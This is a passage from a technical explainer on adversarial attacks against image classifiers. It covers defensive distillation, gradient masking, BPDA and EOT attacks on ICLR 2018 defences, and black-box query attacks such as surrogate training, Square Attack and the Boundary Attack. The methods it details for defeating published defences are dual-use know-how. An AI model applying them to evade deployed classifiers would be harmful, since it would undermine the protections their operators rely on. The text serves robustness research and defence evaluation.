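|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* reported that the defence also stopped the one-step sign attack.

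### A division restores the attack

Carlini and Wagner published their refutation the same month. The attack in the original tests had used the probabilities' gradients, and these gradients had vanished. Using the logits instead was not enough to fix the attack, because it treats a change in any logit as equally important. For example, it will not alter a pixel if doing so raises the target label's logit by 10 but also raises another label's logit from −100 to −85, even though that other label has no chance of being predicted either way. Distillation makes such irrelevant changes about 100 times larger.

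So Carlini and Wagner went back to the probabilities, but divided the logits by the training temperature before applying the softmax. In the example above, this turns a gap of 1,000 back into a gap of 10. They also made two minor changes to how the attack chooses pixels. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. The comparison somewhat favours the undistilled network, since they had tuned the attack to beat distillation, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

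The attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* avoid the softmax by working on the difference between logits. They succeeded every time on distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner later used a similar logit-difference attack against the ten detectors.

This 100% is not directly comparable with the original 0.45%, because the new attacks had no limit on the size of the change, but the changes were still small. The version that minimises the number of altered pixels changed 19 on average on MNIST, far below the original limit of 112. For the L2 version, distillation raised the mean distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The older attack still did worse as the temperature rose, but for the new L2 attack on MNIST the correlation between temperature and distance was only −0.05. Raising the temperature made the old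 attack fail without making the network more robust.

Oddly, dividing the logits by the temperature did not make the one-step sign attack work, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* does not explain why. In their black-box paper, Papernot and colleagues instead trained an undistilled surrogate to imitate a distilled network and computed the sign attack on the surrogate. The resulting images fooled the distilled network at every temperature tested, even though the same attack failed when they computed it directly on the distilled network.

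In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, the inventors Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that defensive distillation destroyed the gradients attackers needed instead of reducing the model's error. Their revised version kept the temperature at 1 throughout and added a class for suspicious inputs. On MNIST, direct attacks and attacks computed on surrogate models had similar success rates, which they took as a sign that the new version was less likely to mask gradients. They called the evaluation preliminary, and attackers could still evade the defence with some settings.

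### When training rewards a bad gradient

Distillation makes the gradient vanish, but a network can also have a large gradient that points in an unhelpful direction. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* how adversarial training with a one-step attack can produce such a gradient.

The network has two ways to lower its loss on the altered training images. It can become robust, so that no change within the budget produces a high loss. Or it can develop a gradient that misleads the one-step attack, so that the altered images are easy to classify. In that case

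$$L(x_{\text{one-step}}) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x')$$

where the left side is the loss that training measures and the right side is the worst loss within the budget. Training cannot distinguish between the two outcomes, because it only ever sees the left side. The problem arises because the attack uses the network's own gradient. Each update to the weights therefore changes the attack as well as the network's response to it.

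Tramèr and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and others had trained on one-step attacks with budgets of up to 16 brightness levels. They also devised an attack that starts with a random step. It moves every value up or down by 8 levels at random, computes the gradient there, and uses the remaining 8 levels to follow its sign. The table shows how often each network gave a wrong label:

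| Attack, with a budget of 16 levels | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The one-step attack barely affects the adversarially trained network, so a developer who ran only that test would think the network was very robust. But another network's gradient works better against it than its own, while the opposite is true for the ordinary network. A random step followed by one gradient step also works better than two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the gradients near the original images are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. The effect is weaker in a second network, Inception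 ResNet v2. Another network's gradient still works better than its own, causing an error rate of 31.0% compared with 21.4%, but two gradient steps work better than a random step followed by one gradient step.

Adversarial training weakened the one-step attack itself. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by testing the attack's images on networks that had no adversarial training. Images computed on the ordinary Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 39.2% of the time, while those computed on the adversarially trained version fooled it 31.1% of the time. This suggests that the trained network's low error rate came at least partly from masking, and not only from learning to recognise images altered by the attack.

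However, the average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10). When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they found that it curved sharply very close to the original image. This curvature hid the direction in which the loss increased farther from the image. The random step helps because it moves the attacker out of this region before the attack computes a gradient.

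Papernot and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2016. They trained one network on sign attacks with a budget of 0.15 and another on sign attacks with a budget of 0.3, then attacked both with a budget of 0.4. Against the first network, the direct attack succeeded 43.29% of the time and an attack computed on a surrogate succeeded 71.25% of the time. Against the second, the rates were 29.56% and 10.30%. They concluded that training on larger changes prevents the surrogate attack. But all these attacks took a single step, so the results are little evidence of how the networks would hold up against stronger attacks such as projected gradient descent.

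Adding the random step to the training attack does not solve the problem either. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST, accuracy was above 90% against the attack used in training but 18.0% against twenty steps of projected gradient descent.

Tramèr and colleagues' own solution, ensemble adversarial training, also trains the network on images altered using other networks, whose weights stay fixed. The network cannot weaken those attacks by changing its own gradient. For Inception v3, the highest error rate across 20 attacks computed on other networks fell from 40.8% to 34.0%, while the error rate on unaltered images rose from 22.0% to 23.6%. Two gradient steps were again a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step, so the training had reduced the masking and made the network's weaknesses easier to measure. But the new network was about as vulnerable as the old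 one to direct attacks that took several steps or started with a random step, and Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness only against black-box attackers.

### Gradients hidden by design

Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design necessarily causes it, rather than when a network learns it in training. They divide obfuscated gradients into three kinds: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding.

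A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero, but raising it past 0.70 switches the seventh digit from 0 to 1, and the loss jumps. An attacker who can change each brightness value by up to 0.031, the usual limit, can still switch a digit for more than half of all possible values. The developers shattered the gradient while trying to make the network less linear, because Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linearity for adversarial examples.

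Numerical problems can also shatter a gradient, so defensive distillation arguably belongs here too. Its gradients vanish, but Athalye and colleagues generally use "vanishing" for a problem in very long computations.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. One such defence enlarges a 299×299-pixel image by a random amount and places it at a random position on a blank 331×331-pixel square, which gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. An attacker with the weights can compute the exact gradient for any one combination, but the defence will probably use a different one next time, and the attack may then fail. The defence's developers tested attacks that allowed for a small set of combinations, but thought it computationally impossible to allow for many more.

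Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence performs a long series of computations, each using the result of the one before. Backpropagation goes back through all of them, multiplying the gradient at every step. PixelDefend, for example, tries to repair a picture by replacing its pixel values one after another with more likely ones. If each of the 3,072 replacements in a CIFAR-10 photograph shrank the gradient by 10%, the final gradient would be about $10^{-141}$ times its original size. If each enlarged it by 10%, the gradient would grow by a factor of about $10^{127}$. 32-bit arithmetic can't represent either factor. PixelDefend's developers dismissed the possibility of an attack through the whole system, partly because of the vanishing gradients. Defense-GAN has a similar problem because it replaces each picture with a close match from an image-generating network, which it finds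 by running its own gradient descent.

Some defences obfuscate gradients in more than one way. Image quilting, one of the transformations Guo and colleagues tested, rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images in steps that are random and non-differentiable. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons each time the network runs, so its gradients are stochastic. Athalye and colleagues found that it also divides by numbers very close to zero during backpropagation, which makes the gradients explode.

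## How do attackers get round hidden gradients?

An attacker does not need a defended model's exact gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and can still succeed if they raise the loss on average. Athalye and colleagues used this to attack all three kinds of obfuscated gradient. They replaced shattered gradients with approximations, averaged stochastic ones, and avoided vanishing or exploding ones by changing what the attack searches over. They tested these techniques on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

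### Replacing a step that has no gradient

Many defences put a processing step $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$, so the system computes $f(g(x))$ for an image $x$. The system's gradient is the classifier's gradient at the processed image multiplied by the derivative of $g$. If $g$ rounds its input, that derivative is zero almost everywhere, and so is the system's gradient.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps $g$ when computing the model's output, but swaps it for a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Defences of this kind usually change an image only a little, so $g(x) \approx x$. The simplest substitute is therefore the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. At a point $\hat{x}$, this gives

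$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the image through the defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change the original image.

Suppose a defence rounds a single input to the nearest multiple of 0.25, and the classifier says "yes" if the rounded value is above 0.4. Its score is the rounded value minus 0.4. The attacker starts at 0.40 and wants a "no", so the score has to fall below zero:

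| Input | After rounding | Score | Answer | True gradient | Gradient with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0.37 | 0.25 | −0.15 | No | 0 | 1 |

With the true gradient, the attack stays at 0.40. BPDA treats the rounding as the identity, which gives a gradient of 1, so the attacker lowers the input by 0.01 at a time. The first two steps don't change the score, but the third takes the input below 0.375 and flips the answer.

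The attacker still has to round the input when computing the output. Without rounding, 0.40 is not above 0.4, so the attacker would think the output was already "no" and stop, while the real system would still output "yes". Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute for both the output and the gradient was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend.

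The same trick works for a layer anywhere in the network, using any differentiable function close enough to the original as the substitute. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, warn that BPDA often makes an attack worse unless the attacker applies it very carefully. One mistake is to replace parts of a defence that are already differentiable. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defence that hides random parts of an image and then estimates them. Its developers had apparently used BPDA for the whole process, although only the estimation needed a substitute because the hiding step was differentiable.

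### Averaging over random choices

If a defence transforms each image at random, the gradient for one transformation may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT), a method Athalye had published with other colleagues in 2017, looks for an image that raises the average loss over all the transformations. If $t$ is a transformation drawn from the distribution $T$, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, L(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x L(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(t_i(x))$$

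The equality holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step, the attacker draws $n$ transformations, computes a gradient for each and moves in the direction of the average gradient. The attacker has to know the distribution of the defence's random transformations, but not which one will be used next.

For example, suppose four draws give gradients of 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for the same pixel. The average is 0.2, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. An attacker who saw only the second draw would darken it.

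EOT gives a better estimate of the gradient at the current image, but *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) notes that this estimate gives no information about the gradient a short distance away. If the averaged loss is bumpy, the attack can still get stuck. The paper recommends combining EOT with a method that smooths the loss around the image.

### Searching among images the defence leaves alone

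Some defences run a long optimisation to move each image onto a set of "natural" images before classifying it. An attacker who computes the gradient through the whole optimisation usually gets one that has vanished or exploded. Reparameterisation avoids the problem by searching only among images that the defence would leave unchanged. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and

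$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

Since the defence $g$ has no effect on these images, the attacker can replace $f(g(h(z)))$ with $f(h(z))$ and compute the gradient with respect to $z$ without going through $g$.

A defence might move a point on a plane, in thousands of tiny steps, to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1. The attacker can write the input as $(\cos z, \sin z)$, which the defence leaves unchanged because it is always on the circle, and search for an angle $z$ that fools the classifier. For images, this method requires a good description of the ones the defence leaves unchanged, and it fails if the defence changes the images that description produces.

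### Nine defences from one conference

In a talk about their results, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 papers on defences at ICLR 2018. They studied the nine that claimed robustness against white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. They left out two papers with proofs and one in which Tramèr and colleagues claimed only black-box robustness for ensemble adversarial training. They did not account for the remaining paper.

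The developers of these defences had tested them, and Athalye and colleagues estimate that most of the papers devoted about half their length to that testing. They first reproduced the developers' results using the original, weaker attacks, and then tried stronger ones. They also showed their findings to the developers.

They used the perturbation budget and distance measure each paper had declared, so that a successful attack would refute the original claim. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked every test image and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 random images and tried to force a randomly chosen wrong label.

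The previous section covered most of the nine defences. The others are two forms of adversarial training and a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how an image's nearest neighbours are spread out.

| Defence | Type of masking | Technique used | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | Shattered | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
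| Image transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | BPDA, EOT or both | Over 60% | 0% |
| LID detector | Shattered | Confident adversarial examples that ignore the detector | No comparable figure | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic and exploding | EOT, later replaced by BPDA | No comparable figure | 0%, later corrected to 0.1% |
| Random resizing | Stochastic | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
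| PixelDefend | Vanishing | BPDA | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | BPDA | 96% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | Projected gradient descent | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | Iterative attack | 16% | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues counted six of the defences as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The defences used different data sets and budgets, so the rows are not a ranking. For instance, an accuracy of 0% on ImageNet is weak evidence of how a defence would have done on MNIST.

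### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding has no useful gradient. Its developers knew this, so they designed their own attack to work on the encoded ones and zeros. Against that attack, a model using the encoding was 50% accurate, or 80% if they also used the attack for adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead. When computing the gradient, they replaced the $k$-th digit with a ramp, where $l$ is the number of levels:

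$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\; 0),\; 1)$$

With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these values up to whole numbers gives the real encoding, 1111110000. Each of the first six values rises with the brightness, so the attacker has a gradient to use.

Without adversarial training, this attack reduced accuracy to 1% at half the usual budget and 0% at the full budget, so the encoding alone was no better than an ordinary network. With adversarial training, accuracy fell to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding made the network less robust because it led the developers to train against a weak attack, which did not prepare the network for a stronger one.

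Other developers later had the same problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence trained against projected gradient descent with BPDA. It was less robust than the same network with adversarial training alone, which kept over 40% accuracy. This was probably because the attack used to train the defence was too weak.

### Image transformations

Athalye and colleagues chose a technique to suit each of the five transformations that Guo and colleagues had tested:

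- **Cropping and rescaling** is random but differentiable, so they used EOT.
- **Reducing the number of brightness levels** and **JPEG compression** are not differentiable, so they used BPDA with the identity function.
- **Total variance minimisation**, which drops random pixels and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the rest, and **image quilting** are both random and hard to differentiate, so they combined EOT with BPDA.

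In the original tests, the strongest of these defences kept accuracy above 60% when the total change to an image was 1% of its L2 norm, the smallest change tested. With changes of the same size, the new attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong label every time.

It is debatable whether this attack kept to the declared threat model. In the original tests, the attacker never knew which transformation the defence would apply. But Guo and colleagues had also argued that a random, non-differentiable transformation would be hard to beat even for an attacker who knew both the classifier and the transformation. They thought such an attacker would need a change that worked for the whole range of possible transformed images. EOT searches for such a change, and the attack found one. It therefore refuted their argument about an informed attacker, but not their measurements,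 which assumed an uninformed one.

The developers replied privately that the defence might be stronger if the attacker lacked complete information about the quilting process. Athalye and colleagues included this reply in a footnote but neither disputed nor tested it, so the case study does not show how much protection this secrecy would provide.

Guo and colleagues had also combined several transformations, which improved accuracy by one or two percentage points in their black-box tests. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that they had broken such defences only one part at a time. They argued that a combination of weak defences is usually not much stronger than its best part, unless there is reason to think the parts cover each other's weaknesses.

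### A detector based on nearest neighbours

The LID detector measures the distances from an image to its $k$ nearest neighbours in a batch of normal images, using the activity of a layer of the network rather than the raw pixels. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

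Three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a result of 1.4, while distances of 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 16.2. A high value therefore means the neighbours are all about equally far away. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) found that adversarial examples tended to have higher values than normal images, and trained a simple classifier on the values from every layer to tell the two apart.

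Its developers also tried an informed attack, adding a penalty for high LID values to Carlini and Wagner's attack. It failed at least 95.7% of the time on 1,000 images from each of three data sets, and they concluded that an attacker gained nothing by taking LID into account.

Athalye and colleagues concluded instead that the search had got stuck, because the attack had no limit on the size of the change and so should always have succeeded. It got stuck because the gradient shows how to change the distances to the image's current nearest neighbours, but as the image changes, other images become its nearest neighbours and the old direction no longer helps.

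They ignored the detector rather than try to repair this gradient, and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. These reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% at a budget of 0.015, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. (The 5% in the table is their summary figure for a budget of 0.031.) The detector therefore failed against an oblivious attacker, so an informed one was unnecessary.

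The developers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended LID as a defence. In their own paper, the developers call the detector a baseline and leave more confident attacks to future work. The result therefore counts more against using LID for protection, and against the claim that it resists informed attacks, than against the research as a whole. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, also found that LID was ineffective against adversarial examples computed on another network.

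### Random resizing

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested random resizing against attacks that accounted for up to 21 of the 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

Their results already suggested that a larger sample would help the attacker. The defended network's accuracy was 97.4% when Carlini and Wagner's attack allowed for one combination, and 62.9% when it allowed for 21. On those 21 combinations themselves, accuracy was only 0.6%, so the attack had overfitted to them. The defended network's lowest accuracy, 32.8%, came from a one-step sign attack on the same 21 combinations, with a budget of 10 brightness levels.

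EOT avoids overfitting because the attacker draws new combinations at every step. The attacker doesn't have to try all 12,528. With a budget of 8 levels, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% and made the network give the attacker's chosen wrong label for every image. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

Xie and colleagues had also added random resizing to an adversarially trained network, which kept 86.1% accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack on 21 combinations. A version of this defence came second of 107 entries in a 2017 competition. Athalye and colleagues gave no result for random resizing combined with adversarial training.

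### A correction to the case study

Stochastic activation pruning is more likely to keep neurons with high activity. If a neuron has 10% of its layer's total activity and the defence makes ten random draws, the chance of keeping it is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If the defence keeps the neuron, it divides the neuron's value by 0.65 so the layer's average output stays the same.

The developers had tested the pruning defence only with a one-step attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using EOT with ten draws per step and reported 0% accuracy at the usual budget of 0.031. But two years later, Dhillon, the pruning paper's first author, and Carlini, one of the attackers, showed that the attack had been run on the wrong defence.

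The original defence averages its output over many runs of the network. Carlini had left out this averaging when he rebuilt the defence, which lowered its accuracy on unaltered images. He had then doubled the number of draws to get back to the published accuracy of about 83%, so the rebuilt defence switched off fewer neurons. The 2018 attack did not work against the correct version with 100 runs per image. Even after 10,000 steps, it produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time.

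Dhillon and Carlini then computed adversarial examples on the network without pruning, and these succeeded 70% of the time. Since the undefended network's gradients worked better than the defence's own, they used BPDA, keeping the pruning when computing the output and removing it when computing the gradient. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

The defence was as weak as the case study had said, but the evidence published in 2018 did not show this. Dhillon and Carlini found the mistake only because both teams had released their code.

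### PixelDefend

PixelDefend changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 16 levels when it repairs the image. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tried to attack the whole system, but the gradients vanished. After about ten hours of computation for 100 images, the attack returned the original images unchanged. They gave two more reasons to think the defence would be hard to beat. Gradient descent worked badly on the likelihood of an image, and the model that judged likelihood was trained separately from the classifier, so a change that fooled one was less likely to fool the other. They released their code and invited others to attack it.

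Athalye and colleagues avoided the long calculation by using BPDA with the identity function. They ran PixelDefend normally to get the repaired image, then computed the gradient through the classifier alone. PixelDefend makes only small changes, so the approximation was good enough to reduce accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

Song and colleagues reported 70% accuracy when they combined PixelDefend with one-step adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues combined PixelDefend with the stronger training method of Mądry and colleagues, and found that the defence added no robustness.

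### Defense-GAN

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) claimed robustness against an attacker who knows every detail of the classifier and the defence. The defence uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. Given an input $x$, it searches from several random starting points for the $z$ that minimises $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$, then passes $G(z)$ to the classifier.

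Athalye and colleagues first tried reparameterisation. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave any image made by the generator unchanged, so they searched for adversarial examples among those images by minimising

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong. They found one for every test digit, in under a minute each. The mean L2 distance from the original was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. These images would have defeated a perfect Defense-GAN, but they did not defeat the real one. Its gradient descent often fails to find the closest image, so it moved the adversarial examples to slightly different images that the classifier got right.

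BPDA worked better, but it still left Defense-GAN with 55% accuracy at a distance of up to 4.0, which is a large change for an MNIST digit. Athalye and colleagues presented the defence as an open challenge in their talk.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues solved this problem in a 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) by combining reparameterisation with EOT. They too searched among the generator's images, but they added a small random shift to each one and looked for images that still fooled the classifier on average. Such images are more likely to survive Defense-GAN's imprecise search. At the same budget, accuracy fell to 3%, or 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended. Accuracy had stayed at 55% in 2018 because the attack was weak.

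### Adversarial training holds up

The two remaining defences did not obfuscate their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either. Cascade adversarial training, by Taesik Na and colleagues, computes many-step adversarial examples on one network and adds them to the training data of a second. The rest of the second network's adversarial training uses one-step examples, which take less computation. Its developers had tested the defence with Carlini and Wagner's attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training keeps over 70% accuracy at that budget.

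Athalye and colleagues offered Mądry and colleagues' network as their other open challenge, and said they had not been able to break it at all.

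## Does keeping the model itself secret stop attacks?

The techniques in the previous section all need the classifier's weights, because even when a defence has no usable gradient, the attacker runs backpropagation through the classifier behind it. When a company offers its model only as an online service, an attacker does not have the weights and must work from the service's answers. The attacker can train a surrogate on the answers, estimate gradients from the scores, or search using only the final label. All three methods have worked in experiments, so secrecy does not stop attacks, but it forces the attacker to send queries. Defenders have tried to make those queries less informative or to detect them.

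### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Papernot and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models automatically on data its customers uploaded. The researchers uploaded the MNIST training images themselves, but MetaMind never showed them the weights or the architecture, and its service returned only labels. The attack had five steps:

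1. Collect a few images of the right kind. They used 150 from the MNIST test set.
2. Ask the target to label them.
3. Train a surrogate on those labels.
4. Make an altered copy of each image, chosen to teach the surrogate more about the target.
5. Ask the target to label the copies, retrain the surrogate on everything so far, and go back to step 4.

The copies come from the surrogate's own gradient. If the target gave image $x$ the label $y$, and $F_y$ is the surrogate's score for that label, the new image is

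$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_y(x))$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. This puts the new images where the surrogate's output is changing quickly, which is where it most needs the target's help. Random noise did not work as a source of new images. Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400 labelled inputs, the figure Papernot and colleagues give, or 150 images into 9,600.

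They then ran the one-step sign attack on the surrogate and sent the results to MetaMind, whose model misclassified 84.24% of them at a budget of 0.3. The surrogate labelled only 81.2% of unaltered test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's model. A second surrogate, which started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, labelled only 67.0% correctly, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. Attacks on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google needed only 800 queries to reach success rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

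These conditions are easy for an attacker, because digits vary little and a budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the standard one for CIFAR-10. At the same budget, the success rate was 64% to 69% on small photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign, with 500 or 1,000 starting images. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* objected in 2017 that nobody had yet shown the method working on more varied photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

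Hiding the target's gradients does not stop this attack, because the attacker uses the surrogate's gradients instead. This let it get past defensive distillation and one-step adversarial training with a budget of 0.15, but not adversarial training with a budget of 0.3. The target does not need gradients at all. A neural surrogate matched the predictions of a nearest-neighbour classifier on about 82% of test images, but those of a decision tree on only 63%.

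In a larger test, *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) attacked nine recent defences on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Their attacker had between 1% and 100% of the original training images and replaced the original labels with the defended model's answers, so that a surrogate trained on them would learn to imitate the defence as well as the classifier. Seven of the nine defences raised accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. Most of the defences' developers had concentrated on white-box attacks. Mahmood and colleagues argue that developers need to test against both white-box and black-box attacks, because a defence that masks gradients can do well against a white-box attack and still fail against an attacker who knows less.

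### Estimating the gradient from scores

Some services return a probability for every class. An attacker can use these to measure the gradient one colour value at a time, by raising the value slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is the size of the change and $e_i$ picks out the $i$-th value. If the loss is 0.425 when a value is 0.01 brighter and 0.415 when it is 0.01 darker, the slope is 0.010 / 0.02 = 0.5.

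Estimating a gradient this way takes many queries, two for each input value. One gradient for a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries, and twenty steps of projected gradient descent would take 122,880. A single gradient for a standard ImageNet photograph would take 301,056. *ZOO* (2017) nevertheless built an attack on such estimates. The attack did about as well as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. It did much better than attacks using surrogate models, because it avoids the loss from transferring the result from one model to another.

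Later attacks need far fewer queries because they change every value at once. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual formula:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a list of random numbers as long as the image, $\mu$ is a small step, and $f$ is the gap between the two highest probabilities, which the attacker wants to close. Directions that change the gap more get more weight in the average. With 50 random directions, the estimate takes 51 queries instead of 6,144. It is much rougher, but good enough for an attack that takes many small steps. The Bandit attack needs even fewer queries because it relies on the gradient changing little from one step to the next and on neighbouring pixels having similar gradients.

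*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. The attack picks a square patch of the image at random, shifts its colours by the full budget, and keeps the change only if the model's scores move towards a misclassification. It starts with large squares and uses smaller ones later. On ImageNet, it needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best previous attack. When Javeri and colleagues ran it on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.05, it succeeded on 99.38% of images, after 112 queries on average.

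Gradient masking doesn't affect Square Attack, because the attack never uses gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack could beat white-box gradient attacks on standard benchmarks, despite having much less access to the model.

### Using only the final label

If the service returns only a label, most small changes to an image have no visible effect. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* solves this by starting from an image that the model already gets wrong and working backwards. Its Boundary Attack goes like this:

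1. Start from random noise that the model doesn't give the original label. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label starts from a real picture with that label.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original photograph.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. If the label is still wrong after that, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the last one that worked.
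5. Repeat until the steps towards the original become tiny.

The attack moves the image along the boundary between the right label and the wrong ones, bringing it steadily closer to the original. It also adjusts its step size. Close up, the boundary looks almost flat, so about half of the sideways steps should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them.

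The Boundary Attack's final changes were about as small as those from attacks with full access. On CIFAR-10, its median L2 distance works out at about 0.13, compared with 0.15 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST, it did somewhat worse, at about 1.7 compared with 1.3. It also broke defensive distillation, unsurprisingly, because multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is highest.

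The weakness of label-only attacks is the number of queries they need. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, say that these attacks often need up to tens of thousands of queries, most of them very similar to one another.

### Rounding scores and adding noise

The simplest defence against score-based attacks is to return less precise scores. If brightening a pixel moves a probability from 0.6612 to 0.6609, a service that rounds to two decimal places returns 0.66 both times, and the attacker learns nothing. But an attacker can still make changes large enough to move the rounded score. Returning only the label rules out attacks that need scores, and a direct attack may then take thousands of queries instead of a hundred or so. It doesn't stop attacks that use a surrogate, though, and one of these succeeded against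 MetaMind, which returned only labels.

A defender can also add random noise to the input or the scores, so that the attacker can't tell whether a small change in the scores came from changing a pixel or from the noise. The attacker can send the same image repeatedly and average the scores, but this is slow, because cutting the noise to a tenth takes 100 repeats.

Javeri and colleagues compared several such defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, allowing the attacker up to 1,000 queries for each. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded:

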